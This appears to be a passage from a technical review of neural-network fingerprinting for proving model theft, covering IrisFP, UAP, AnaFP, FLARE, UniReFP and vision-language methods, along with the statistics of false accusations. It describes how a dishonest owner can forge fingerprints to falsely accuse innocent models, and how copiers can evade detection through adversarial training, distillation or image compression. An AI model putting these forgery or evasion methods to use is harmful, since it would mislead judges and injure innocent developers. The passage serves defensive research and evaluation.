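| Dataset | IrisFP, ResNet-18 source | UAP, ResNet-18 source | IrisFP, MobileNet-V2 source | UAP, MobileNet-V2 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
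| CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.346 | 0.978 | 0.412 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.677 | 0.886 | 0.723 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.816 | 0.716 | 0.960 | 0.735 |
| MNIST | 0.704 | 0.946 | 0.577 | 0.544 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.411 | 0.863 | 0.633 |

IrisFP did better than all four other methods in nine of the ten cases. The exception was MNIST with a ResNet-18 source, where the UAP method reached 0.946. On CIFAR-10, IrisFP had high AUCs where the UAP method's were below 0.5, as one would expect if preparation with adversarially trained copies helps.

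However, with a ResNet-18 source on Tiny-ImageNet, IrisFP was barely better than guessing, even though the copies used for selection were made with the same kind of adversarial training as the test copies. Some of the better results also varied widely between runs. The AUC of 0.816 on FashionMNIST had a standard deviation of 0.190 over five runs, so an owner who generated a single fingerprint could get one that performed much worse.

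The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarially trained copies. IrisFP also differs from the other methods in where it places its inputs, how it groups them and how it sets thresholds, and Geng and colleagues did not run it without those three copies. IrisFP uses the copies only to choose among inputs it has already generated, so they can't help if none of those inputs works on adversarially trained copies. Lukas and colleagues instead propose using such copies to guide the search for inputs.

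AnaFP's results suggest that such preparation isn't always necessary. Its pool of derived models contains only fine-tuned and distilled copies, yet in the test by Yang and colleagues, AnaFP had AUCs of 0.983 on adversarially trained copies for CIFAR-10 and 0.930 on those for CIFAR-100. The UAP method reached 0.783 and 0.802 on the same copies. AnaFP's inputs lie further beyond the source model's boundary than the smallest successful perturbation, which may be enough to withstand moderate adversarial training. Nobody has tested AnaFP on the copies that Geng and colleagues made, on which the older methods did much worse.

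## From match rates to a verdict, and the risk of false accusation

Lukas and colleagues set their decision thresholds for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 by experiment, rising from 63 percent at a perturbation bound of 0.01 to 87 percent at 0.15. They give no formula, but both thresholds lie almost exactly halfway between the average match rates of derived and independent models. At a bound of 0.01, the averages are 85 and 42 percent, with a midpoint of 63.5.

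Setting the threshold at a midpoint treats both kinds of error as equally serious. The owner loses some business when a copy is missed, but a false accusation can put an innocent developer through a lawsuit. An owner who wants to avoid false accusations has to set the threshold higher and miss more copies.

### How often a threshold of 63 percent is wrong

Suppose the owner sends 100 fingerprint inputs, made with a bound of 0.01, and flags any suspect that matches at least 63 of them. Assume for now that every independent model has the same 42 percent chance of matching each input, and that the inputs don't influence one another. The number of matches $X$ then follows a binomial distribution:

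$$\Pr[X \ge 63] = \sum_{k=63}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.42^{k}\, 0.58^{100-k} \approx 0.000019$$

An independent model averages 42 matches with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the threshold of 63 matches is more than four standard deviations above the average. The owner would falsely accuse about one independent model in 53,000. A copy with an 85 percent chance of matching each input would fall below the threshold about once in 60 million cases.

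These figures allow only for sampling error, which comes from the choice of inputs in the fingerprint, and not for differences between independent models. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the match rates of the five independent models that Lukas and colleagues tested have a standard deviation of 9.6 points. With 100 inputs, sampling error alone would give about 5 points. If all five models had the same chance of matching, a spread this wide would occur only about once in 200 such tests. The match rates of the five retrained copies varied just as much.

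Lukas and colleagues don't report the spread for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.01. As an illustration, suppose that both groups vary as much as on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 10 points around averages of 42 and 85, and that match rates follow a normal distribution:

| Threshold (%) | Independent models flagged (%) | Copies missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 70 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 75 | 0.05 | 16 |

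At the published threshold, the owner now falsely accuses one in 56 independent models, nearly a thousand times the rate expected from sampling error alone. Raising the threshold to 75 percent makes false accusations rare again, but one in six copies then goes undetected. The exact rates depend on the assumption of a normal distribution, and five models are far too few to check it.

More queries would help only a little, because they reduce only sampling error, which accounts for a quarter of the variance in this example. Even with unlimited queries, a threshold of 63 percent would flag about 0.8 percent of independent models. Geng and colleagues saw a similar levelling off when they varied the number of queries for IrisFP. With a MobileNet-V2 source model on Fashion-MNIST, the AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, but by less than 0.01 between 200 and 800.

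The chance that an accusation is correct also depends on what fraction of the suspects are copies. Suppose an owner checks 1,000 competing services, of which ten are copies. With the error rates in the top row of the table, the owner flags nearly all ten copies and about 18 independent services, so most of the accusations are false. An accusation based on the same fingerprint is much more likely to be correct against a single suspect whom the owner already had good reason to distrust, such as a former customer who had sent the source model millions of queries.

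### What small test sets can prove

A researcher who tests a fingerprint on $n$ independent models and sees no false positives has not shown that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate (%) |
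|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 35 | 8 |
| 120 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 |

Lukas and colleagues reached their AUC of 1.0 with at most ten independent models, so the false accusation rate could still be as high as a quarter. Peng and colleagues had 35 independent CIFAR-10 models left for testing after they trained their encoder, so their perfect score is compatible with a rate of up to 8 percent. Geng and colleagues tested 120 independent models, so a method that flagged none of them could still have a rate of up to 2.5 percent.

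Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the researcher fixed the threshold before the test. The researcher can identify the threshold behind an AUC of 1.0 only after seeing the scores, and that threshold may not work as well on new models.

The formula also treats the tested models as a random sample of the models an owner might accuse. Geng and colleagues tested 120 independent models, 20 from each of six architectures. If all 20 networks of each architecture behaved alike, the test would effectively cover only six models, and the bound would be 39 percent. The correct bound lies between 2.5 and 39 percent, depending on how much networks with the same architecture differ. An owner therefore learns more from testing a new architecture than from testing another random start of one already tested.

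### Why an AUC does not settle the error rate

An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an owner has to pick one. Two fingerprints with the same AUC can perform completely differently at the thresholds that matter. Suppose an owner tests two fingerprints on 100 copies and 100 independent models. With fingerprint A, ten independent models score above every copy, and the other 90 score below every copy. With fingerprint B, ten copies score below every independent model, and the other 90 score above all of them.

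| | Fingerprint A | Fingerprint B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies detected when at most 1% of independent models are flagged | 0% | 90% |
| Independent models cleared when at most 1% of copies are missed | 90% | 0% |

In a dispute, the owner can use fingerprint B to catch most copies without falsely accusing anyone. Fingerprint A is useless for this because none of its ten highest-scoring models is a copy.

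Geng and colleagues measured both kinds of rate for ResNet-18 source models, allowing errors of 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. IrisFP detected the most copies and cleared the most independent models on all five datasets. ADV-TRA, which follows a path across several decision boundaries, was closer to fingerprint B, detecting many copies but clearing few independent models. The UAP method cleared a fairly steady share of independent models but detected fewer copies, especially on Fashion-MNIST. IPGuard did badly on both measures.

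However, the results at 1 percent are fragile. One percent of 120 independent models is 1.2 models, so the threshold depends on the one or two that score highest. A different set of 120 could move it considerably.

IrisFP also shows how a high AUC translates into errors. It flags a suspect that matches a large enough share of its 40 groups of pictures, and Geng and colleagues varied that share. For the MobileNet-V2 source model on Fashion-MNIST, the AUC was 0.963, and accuracy peaked at about 0.937 when the required share was between 0.45 and 0.50. Accuracy here is the average of the share of copies detected and the share of independent models cleared, so the two error rates averaged about 6.3 percent. If the two rates were equal, IrisFP would have wrongly flagged seven or eight of the 120 independent models.

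### The claim of 99.99 percent confidence

Peng and colleagues state that their UAP method detects copying with confidence above 99.99 percent using only 20 fingerprints of the suspect model. According to the table of upper bounds, supporting a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would require testing about 30,000 independent models and finding no false positives. The 99.99 percent figure comes from a different calculation, a two-sample t-test.

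Each of the 20 fingerprints gives one similarity score between the suspect and the source model. The test compares the average of these scores, $\bar{s}$, with the average of 20 scores from independent models, $\bar{s}_I$. With standard deviations $v$ and $v_I$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}_I}{\sqrt{(v^2 + v_I^2)/20}}$$

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's true average is below the average for independent models. A large $t$ gives a small p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the suspect were no more similar to the source model than the average independent model. Peng and colleagues repeated the test 30 times with different random fingerprints and averaged the p-values. The averages for the copies were at most about $10^{-9}$. They rejected the null hypothesis for every copy at a significance level of 0.05 and reported a detection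 rate of 100 percent.

The test shows that a copy scores higher than independent models do on average. An accusation needs stronger evidence, because an independent model can also score above the average of its group. Take a suspect on TinyImageNet that nobody copied, with an average similarity of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The independent models on this dataset average about 0.25, also with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the copies average between 0.73 and 0.82. The suspect is closer to the independent models than to the copies, yet

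$$t = \frac{0.45 - 0.25}{\sqrt{(0.15^2 + 0.15^2)/20}} \approx 4.2$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00008. By this reckoning, the owner could accuse the suspect with more than 99.99 percent confidence.

Collecting more fingerprints makes the problem worse, because the denominator shrinks and even a tiny difference becomes significant. With enough fingerprints, the test would reject the null hypothesis for nearly every independent model that scores above its group's average, which could be about half of them.

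The results for independent models don't rule out false accusations. Peng and colleagues report only average p-values for these models, ranging from 0.157, for VGG networks on TinyImageNet, to 1.0. An average of 0.157 over 30 repetitions may include some p-values below 0.05, and in those cases the test would have flagged an independent model as a copy.

A fairer test would compare the suspect with individual independent models. The owner could measure the similarity of $n$ independent models, count the number $b$ that score at least as high as the suspect, and calculate

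$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With 35 independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 2.8 percent. With 120, it is 0.8 percent. Reaching 0.01 percent would take 9,999 independent models, however many fingerprints the owner collected from the suspect. The UAP method's similarity scores for copies and independent models were far apart in the original tests, but 20 fingerprints can't establish how rare an unusual independent model is.

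Another fingerprinting method, dataset inference, shows how misleading such p-values can be. It tests whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's private training pictures than to public ones, for example by placing them further from its decision boundaries. If the difference is significant, the verdict is that the suspect learned from the owner's data, directly or through the source model. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) split the CIFAR-10 training pictures into two non-overlapping halves. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on one half and a VGG16 on the second, both from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned another VGG16 on a noisy version of that second half. The ResNet18 was not derived from either VGG16, and neither VGG16 was derived from it. Dataset inference nevertheless classified all three as stolen, with p-values of $10^{-48}$, $10^{-28}$ and $10^{-21}$.

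Zhu and colleagues think this happened because models trained on similar pictures learn many of the same features. The p-values may well be correct for the two sets of pictures, but it is a mistake to treat any significant difference between the sets as evidence of theft.

Their own method, Holmes, also ends with a t-test on repeated measurements of one suspect, but it adds a margin $\tau$. A trained classifier labels each of the suspect's outputs on many pictures as "stolen" if it resembles the source model. Holmes flags the suspect only if the "stolen" labels outnumber the others by significantly more than the margin. The margin prevents a trivial difference from becoming significant through extra queries alone, but an owner would still need many independent models to choose its size.

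### When the owner is dishonest

False accusations can happen by chance when an owner follows the method, but an owner can also cheat. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines disputes in which a judge decides between an accuser, who claims to own a model, and a suspect. The accuser submits a fingerprint and its recorded labels. The judge checks that the accuser's own model returns those labels, then checks whether the suspect's model returns enough of them.

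These checks don't test how the accuser chose the inputs. A dishonest owner can leave out the part of the search for conferrable examples that protects independent models, and submit ordinary adversarial examples that fool those models too. The suspect's model then matches the fingerprint even though the suspect copied nothing.

Liu and colleagues made this attack stronger by reversing the purpose of the independent pool. The accuser trains several independent models, the set $\mathcal{F}$, and looks for a perturbed picture $\hat{x}$ that fools all of them as well as the accuser's own model $F_A$:

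$$\text{maximise } \ \ell(F_A(\hat{x}), y) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(F(\hat{x}), y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels, so the picture remains easy to recognise.

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the accuser's task hard by requiring a timestamped commitment. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, so the accuser can't alter the model or the fingerprint afterwards. The accuser posts it on a public board that records the time. If the suspect has also posted a commitment, the judge accepts the claim only if the accuser's is older. The accuser must therefore finish the fingerprint before the suspect's model exists, without knowing anything about that model. Liu and colleagues assume only that the accuser has data of the same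 kind as the suspect's training data.

The size of a successful false claim depends on the judge's threshold, which the judge has to fix before receiving any claims. To do so, the judge trains a source model, makes an honest fingerprint for it, and measures match rates on other models. Liu and colleagues describe three ways of turning these into a threshold:

- The independent threshold is the highest match rate among the judge's independent models. It catches most copies, but an innocent model can easily exceed it.
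- The extracted threshold is the lowest match rate among the judge's extracted copies. It makes false claims hardest, but a copier who alters the copy slightly can escape.
- The mixed threshold is the average over both kinds of model. Liu and colleagues consider this the most sensible choice in practice.

The mixed threshold is close to what Lukas and colleagues used, given that their published values lie near the midpoint between the two groups. Liu and colleagues ran the attack with fingerprints of 100 inputs and averaged the results over five runs. For the conferrable method, the suspects' match rates and the judge's thresholds were as follows:

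| Suspect model | Match rate on the false fingerprint (%) | Independent threshold (%) | Mixed threshold (%) | Extracted threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3–99.0 | 28 | 57.5 | 87 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 72.6–93.7 | 14 | 30 | 46 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4 | 21 | 28.5 | 36 |

Every false claim exceeded all three thresholds. The lowest rate for each of the first two datasets came from suspects that differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training pictures, as is usual between competitors. The CIFAR-10 claims would also have passed the thresholds of Lukas and colleagues, which lie between 84 and 86 percent for a perturbation bound of about 0.063, equivalent to a change of 16 levels.

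Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that detects features of faces, and Liu and colleagues didn't know its architecture or training data. They trained their own ResNet-18 on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, together with two independent models to strengthen the attack. Rekognition returned the recorded wrong labels for 68.4 percent of the fingerprint. A judge using any of the three thresholds would have ruled that Amazon's model was a copy of the ResNet-18.

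A dishonest accuser needs neither an accurate model nor much computing power. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0 percent accuracy was enough to beat the mixed threshold against a suspect with 86.3 percent accuracy. The extracted threshold was harder to beat, and a model with 80 percent accuracy failed to do so for conferrable fingerprints. Making the false fingerprint took 13.6 minutes on one graphics processor, plus about three hours to train ten independent models. The accuser can reuse the fingerprint against any number of suspects.

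Without timestamps, the attack is much easier because the accuser can query the suspect's model first and make adversarial examples specifically for it. Liu and colleagues point out that most fingerprinting methods don't mention timestamps, and say they knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment.

Liu and colleagues did not test the UAP method, but a dishonest accuser could also manipulate the encoder that produces its similarity score, because the accuser trains it. Dataset inference has the same weakness, since it relies on a small model that the accuser trains. When Liu and colleagues applied dataset inference honestly to Rekognition, the normalised effect was 0.0 percent, but it rose to 99.9 percent after they perturbed the pictures used to train the small model. Peng and colleagues warn that someone could use the UAP method to draw an innocent provider into a lawsuit, and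 recommend that a trusted third party audit the claim.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the judge to check how the accuser made the fingerprint. In principle, the accuser could supply a verifiable-computation proof, a mathematical certificate that a program ran as specified. The proof would also have to cover the source model's training, because the accuser could otherwise manipulate that model to produce a false fingerprint. Liu and colleagues consider that such a proof would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

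The judge can instead train several independent models and run the submitted fingerprint on them. If the fingerprint flags all of them, the judge rejects the claim. This catches the basic attack, which relies on fooling every model. But an accuser who files many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and then make inputs that fool other models but not those. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

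This check also depends on timestamps. Without them, the accuser can reverse the conferrable method and search for inputs that fool the suspect's model but not other independent models. The judge's models would then all pass, so the claim would look genuine.

Another remedy is for the judge to generate the fingerprint. The accuser commits only to the source model and hands it over if a dispute arises. This works better for fingerprints than for watermarks, which have to be in the model before release. It also means that most models never need a fingerprint, since few are ever disputed. For conferrable examples, the judge would have to train copies of each disputed source model, but could reuse the same independent models for every dispute about the same task. If the judge generates the fingerprint honestly, the accuser can't choose the inputs, but an unusual independent model could still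 match by accident.

The suspect can also defend the model in advance with adversarial training. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 20 epochs of adversarial training reduced an innocent CIFAR-10 model's match rate on the false fingerprint from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, well below the mixed threshold of 57.5 percent. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 83.1 percent, and this training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training. An accuser can respond with larger perturbations, though a judge may be able to spot them. It would also be odd to expect innocent developers to protect themselves with the same technique that copiers use to remove fingerprints.

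*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal, restricts what counts as a match. The fingerprint has to produce a target signature specified in advance, which leaves the accuser less freedom than recording whatever wrong labels the source model gives. Liu and colleagues also attacked two watermarking schemes that assign a target label to each input, and their results suggest that assigning labels is not enough. When the suspect differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training pictures, it gave the assigned label on 69.3 percent of inputs for CIFAR-10 and 87.6 percent for the ten ImageNet classes. The corresponding rates with freely chosen wrong labels were 94.3 and 72.6 percent, so assigned labels made the attack harder on CIFAR-10 and easier on the ImageNet classes. A signature that depends on many answers together could be harder to forge than separate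 labels.

An accuser without pictures like the suspect's may be unable to make inputs that transfer well enough for the attack to work, though Liu and colleagues did not test this case. A hospital that trained a classifier on its own private scans is therefore probably safer from false claims than a firm that used a public dataset.

Requiring evidence beyond the fingerprint makes both honest mistakes and deliberate false claims harder to sustain. Peng and colleagues recommend gathering such evidence before confirming that a model is a copy, even though their method achieved an AUC of 1.0. An accuser could, for example, produce records of the suspect's queries to the source model, and an innocent developer could respond with training logs and saved checkpoints.

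## Fingerprints for reinforcement-learning agents and for models moved to a new task

An owner can compare labels only if the suspect model sorts pictures into the same classes as the source model. A program that plays a video game returns moves, and a network that finds objects in photographs returns labeled boxes, so the owner needs another way to compare outputs and sometimes another kind of input.

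### Masks for game-playing agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. At each step, its network, called the policy, receives a state, such as the latest frames of a game, and picks an action. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) adapted fingerprinting to agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

Two good agents may respond differently to the same state, so there is often no single correct action and no clear mistake to record. An agent's actions also determine which states come next, so an owner can't send it a hundred unrelated pictures without building an artificial game.

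FLARE instead uses a universal mask, one fixed perturbation $r$ that the verifier adds to every state during a short stretch of play. The mask should change the source policy's action in most states without having the same effect on independent policies. For a source policy $\pi_M$ and an independent policy $\pi_i$, the search maximises

$$\ell\bigl(\pi_M(s+r), \hat{\pi}_M(s)\bigr) - \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{\pi}_M(s) = \hat{\pi}_i(s)\bigr]\,\ell\bigl(\pi_i(s+r), \hat{\pi}_i(s)\bigr)$$

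within a perturbation bound of 0.05. Here $\pi(s)$ is the list of action probabilities for state $s$, and $\hat{\pi}(s)$ is the action the policy takes. The first term grows as the mask drives the source policy away from its normal action. The second subtracts the same effect on the independent policy, but only in states where both would normally act alike. FLARE averages it over five independent policies.

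To make a candidate mask, FLARE averages the gradient over 100 states from a game that the source policy has played. It keeps the candidate if the mask changes the source policy's action in at least 80 percent of states (the fooling rate $\delta_r$) and reaches 0.7 on a non-transferability score:

$$\mathrm{nts}(r) = \delta_r \times \max_i \bigl(1 - \mathrm{AA}(\pi_M, \pi_i)\bigr)$$

AA is the action agreement, the share of masked states in which two policies take the same action. At a fooling rate of 0.8, a mask passes only if the agreement is at most 0.125, half the rate expected from choosing randomly among the agents' four actions. But the formula takes the maximum over the five independent policies, so only the least similar one has to disagree this strongly, and a mask could pass even if the other four made the same mistakes as the source policy.

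The search uses no derived policies, whereas the conferrability score is higher for examples that transfer to derived models. Tekgul and Asokan instead rely on making the mask as large as the perturbation bound allows, so a small change to the policy should not undo its effect.

The verifier adds one mask per game to 40 consecutive states, starting at a random moment, and shows the same masked states to the source policy. If the two policies agree in at least half of these states, the mask counts as a vote that the agent is stolen. The verdict is the majority vote across ten masks. The test uses 400 masked states, at most about 5 percent of the states in the games played. In Pong it barely affected the agent's score. In MsPacman it lowered the score by an average of 22 percent of the difference between the agent's normal score and the score from the worst possible moves.

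### Results in Pong and MsPacman

Tekgul and Asokan trained six source policies, using three standard algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) on each of these two Atari games. Unmodified copies agreed with their source in nearly all masked states. Independent policies agreed with the source in less than 50 percent of these states on average, and the vote never flagged one as a copy.

The test used only 15 independent policies for each source policy. Five of them had already been used to make the masks, and the other ten were trained with different algorithms from the source's. The test therefore included no new policy trained with the source's own algorithm, the kind most likely to share the source's weaknesses.

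The next table shows the results after a copier altered the policy. The loss is again a share of the difference between normal and worst possible play.

| Game and algorithm | Agreement, fine-tuned | Loss, fine-tuned | Agreement, 75% pruned and fine-tuned | Loss, 75% pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.94 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.88 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
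| MsPacman, A2C | 0.62 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| MsPacman, DQN | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MsPacman, PPO | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Tekgul and Asokan count an attack as a failure if it lowers the agent's performance by 0.4 or more. By that standard, no fine-tuned or pruned agent evaded detection. However, fine-tuning badly damaged the DQN and PPO agents in MsPacman. A copier would want to keep the agent useful, so those results are weak evidence of whether the fingerprint would detect a copy fine-tuned with less damage.

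In Pong, adversarial training removed the fingerprint, cutting a DQN agent's agreement to 0.04 without lowering its score. In MsPacman, one saved version of the agent played better than the original, and the masks still identified it by six votes to four. The final version, with an agreement of 0.29, was not identified, and its loss of 0.39 was just within the limit. Tekgul and Asokan nevertheless describe this game as a success for FLARE.

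One suggested remedy is for the owner to train the source policy adversarially before making the masks. In Pong, agreement then stayed at 0.84 or higher when a copier repeated the adversarial training. In MsPacman, the copier could avoid detection only by losing 0.55 in performance. This remedy requires changing the model before release, which fingerprinting normally avoids.

Tekgul and Asokan also tested FLARE with its masks replaced by UAPs from an algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation. These UAPs recognised unmodified copies of five of the six source policies but did worse after fine-tuning. For Pong, in states where the copy and the source would normally act alike, agreement was 0.12 with UAPs and 0.92 with FLARE for DQN, and 0.40 and 0.98 for PPO. The difference was smaller for A2C. The UAPs probably did worse because these smaller perturbations end close to the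 policy's decision boundary. The test did not include the trained encoder that Peng and colleagues use with their UAPs.

Tekgul and Asokan also simulated a dishonest owner who makes masks without the term and the filter that protect independent policies. At the normal bound on mask size, the false claim succeeded only against a PPO agent in Pong, where the average agreement was 0.56. Larger masks transferred more easily between PPO agents, so a judge would need to limit mask size and also test the masks on other independent PPO agents.

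FLARE reports an attempt to extract a policy by imitating its actions, but the copies played too poorly to use. Its results therefore cover only copies that start from the source policy's weights.

### Vision models with a new head

Most vision networks have a backbone, which turns a picture into features, and a smaller head, which turns the features into an answer. A copier can keep the backbone of a stolen classifier and attach a new head for object detection, which draws a box around each object, or for segmentation, which labels every pixel. The result is still a derived model, but it no longer returns a single label that the owner can check against a key.

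*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares only which classes appear in a model's output. If a detector finds two dogs and a cat, and a segmentation model labels some pixels "dog" and others "cat", both outputs count as {dog, cat}.

To make the fingerprint, the owner needs a classifier built on the source model's backbone. If the source model is a detector or a segmentation model, the owner freezes its backbone and trains a new head to predict which classes are present. The owner then perturbs ten groups of ten ordinary pictures, minimising this loss for each group:

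$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ pushes all ten pictures towards the same answer on the owner's classifier, with a probability of 0.9 for five randomly chosen classes and 0.1 for the rest.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}$ pulls together the features that the pictures produce inside the backbone, since a copier who replaces the head usually keeps most of the backbone.
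- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}$ measures how much independent classifiers' answers vary within the group. The minus sign makes the search increase this variation.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$ limits the average change to the pixels.

Like FLARE, UniReFP uses independent models but no altered copies in its search. It needs only three independent classifiers.

The verifier turns each answer from the suspect into a list with equal weights for the classes present and zero for the others. The similarity of two lists $s_u$ and $s_v$ is

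$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_u, s_v) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(s_u, s_v)}{\ln 2}$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Identical answers score 1 and answers with no class in common score 0. The suspect's final score is the average over all pairs within each group, then over all groups. In an invented group of three pictures:

| Suspect | Answers to the three pictures | Pair similarities | Group score |
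|---|---|---|---|
| Derived model | {dog, cat}, {dog, cat}, {dog} | 1, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Independent model | {dog}, {cat}, {dog, cat} | 0, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.46 |

The score measures whether a suspect's answers agree with one another, without checking them against a key of classes the owner chose. A model that named the same classes in every picture would therefore score 1 even if it were not a copy.

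### How well repurposed models can be recognised

Geng and colleagues tested UniReFP on the photo datasets Oxford-IIIT Pet, PASCAL VOC and COCO-Stuff. The source models were a ResNet-18 classifier, a Faster R-CNN detector and a U-Net segmentation model. For each change of task, they compared 50 repurposed copies with 50 independent models trained for the new task.

All 18 AUCs were above 0.8, and 13 were at least 0.97. Separation was nearly perfect whenever the source model was a classifier. In those cases, TFP, an older method for classifiers, had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.95 once Geng and colleagues combined it with UniReFP's way of comparing answers. Much of the improvement over label matching therefore comes from the way answers are compared, and the rest comes from the new fingerprints. UniReFP's baselines do not include UAPs.

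Pruning the backbone before changing the task weakened the fingerprint. On COCO, the AUC for segmentation models turned into classifiers fell to about 0.75 when the copier removed 70 percent of the backbone's weights, but it stayed above 0.95 for classifiers turned into segmentation models.

UniReFP also works on copies that keep their original task, but distillation often defeats it. Across the three tasks and three datasets, its AUC on distilled copies was below 0.6 in five of nine cases, with a low of 0.26 for segmentation of pets. After the other alterations, the AUC mostly stayed close to 1.0. A repurposed model keeps the stolen backbone, so the good results for new tasks fit the pattern that copies made from the source model's weights are easier to recognise than newly trained ones. None of the tests combined distillation with a change of task.

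UniReFP handles several tasks, but on copies that remained classifiers, LiteGuard had a higher overall AUC on all three datasets. AnaFP beat both on the pet pictures, the only dataset on which Geng and colleagues tested AnaFP.

### When the classes or the type of data change

UniReFP requires the old and new tasks to share a set of classes. If a copier turns a classifier of animals into a detector of vehicles, the two models share no classes. Geng and colleagues don't expect their method to work in that case, and they know of no other method that does. Reusing a backbone for entirely new classes is common, because a backbone's value lies in its general visual features.

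Some fingerprints also depend on the type of data. Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on a graph neural network that classifies proteins, each represented as a set of nodes and links. They left out the UAP method because it is designed for images and vectors. A fixed perturbation needs inputs of the same shape, but graphs can differ in their number of nodes and in their links. AnaFP reached an AUC of 0.926 on this task, compared with 0.854 for the Anna Karenina Heuristic and 0.636 for IPGuard. Fingerprints made separately for each input can therefore work on graphs, where a universal perturbation has no obvious equivalent.

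### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in free text, so accidental matches are much rarer than in a classifier. In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) perturb ordinary photographs so that the source model gives an absurd answer, such as "ICLR Conference" to the prompt "Detecting copyright."

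An ordinary attack of this kind rarely survives fine-tuning. Their Parameter Learning Attack (PLA) therefore trains against a model that resists:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\Theta'} \ \ell\bigl(F_{\Theta'}(x', q), a\bigr)$$

At each step, the attack changes the picture $x'$ to make the answer $a$ to the question $q$ more likely, and slightly changes a working copy of the model's weights $\Theta'$ to make that answer less likely, leaving the released model unchanged. On copies of LLaVA-1.5 with all their main language weights fine-tuned, PLA pictures produced the chosen answer 52 percent of the time on average, compared with 2 percent for pictures from an ordinary attack. Five unrelated models never gave that answer. A match rate of 50 percent is therefore strong evidence here, though it would be useless for many classifiers. Five models are still too few to establish how rare false matches are.

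Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, retested PLA and proposed a less conspicuous alternative. Their pictures leave the answer sensible but change its choice of words. A secret key marks half of the model's vocabulary, and the perturbation makes the model use marked words more often. Chance alone would put about 50 marked words in an answer of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so an answer with 65 stands out by three standard deviations. The table gives match rates for fully fine-tuned copies of LLaVA-1.5:

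| Fine-tuning data | PLA, Wang and colleagues (%) | PLA, Zhao and colleagues (%) | SIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (V7W) | 49 | 29 | 52 |
| Text in pictures (TextVQA) | 49 | 25 | 59 |
| Paintings | 63 | 49 | 67 |
| Mathematics | 36 | 37 | 49 |

PLA did worse in the retest on three of the four datasets. The choice of question may explain some of this, since Wang and colleagues got average match rates between 40 and 66 percent with different question-answer pairs. On LlavaMix, a publicly released fine-tuned version of LLaVA, the match rate was zero for PLA and 31 percent for SIF.

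SIF matched none of the unrelated models, but Zhao and colleagues set each picture's threshold at the highest score of any unrelated model in a calibration set. No model in that set can exceed that threshold, so a zero match rate is informative only for models outside the set. Zhao and colleagues describe SIF as a tool for screening suspect models and say that a legal claim needs other evidence, such as training logs.

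Someone who steals a model can also run a small second model alongside it and use the small model's answer whenever the two differ sharply. This cut PLA's match rate on LLaVA to 7 percent, while SIF's stayed at 86 percent because its answers look normal. Saving the pictures as JPEG files or shrinking them, which a service may do routinely, reduced PLA's match rate to zero and SIF's to about 20 percent.
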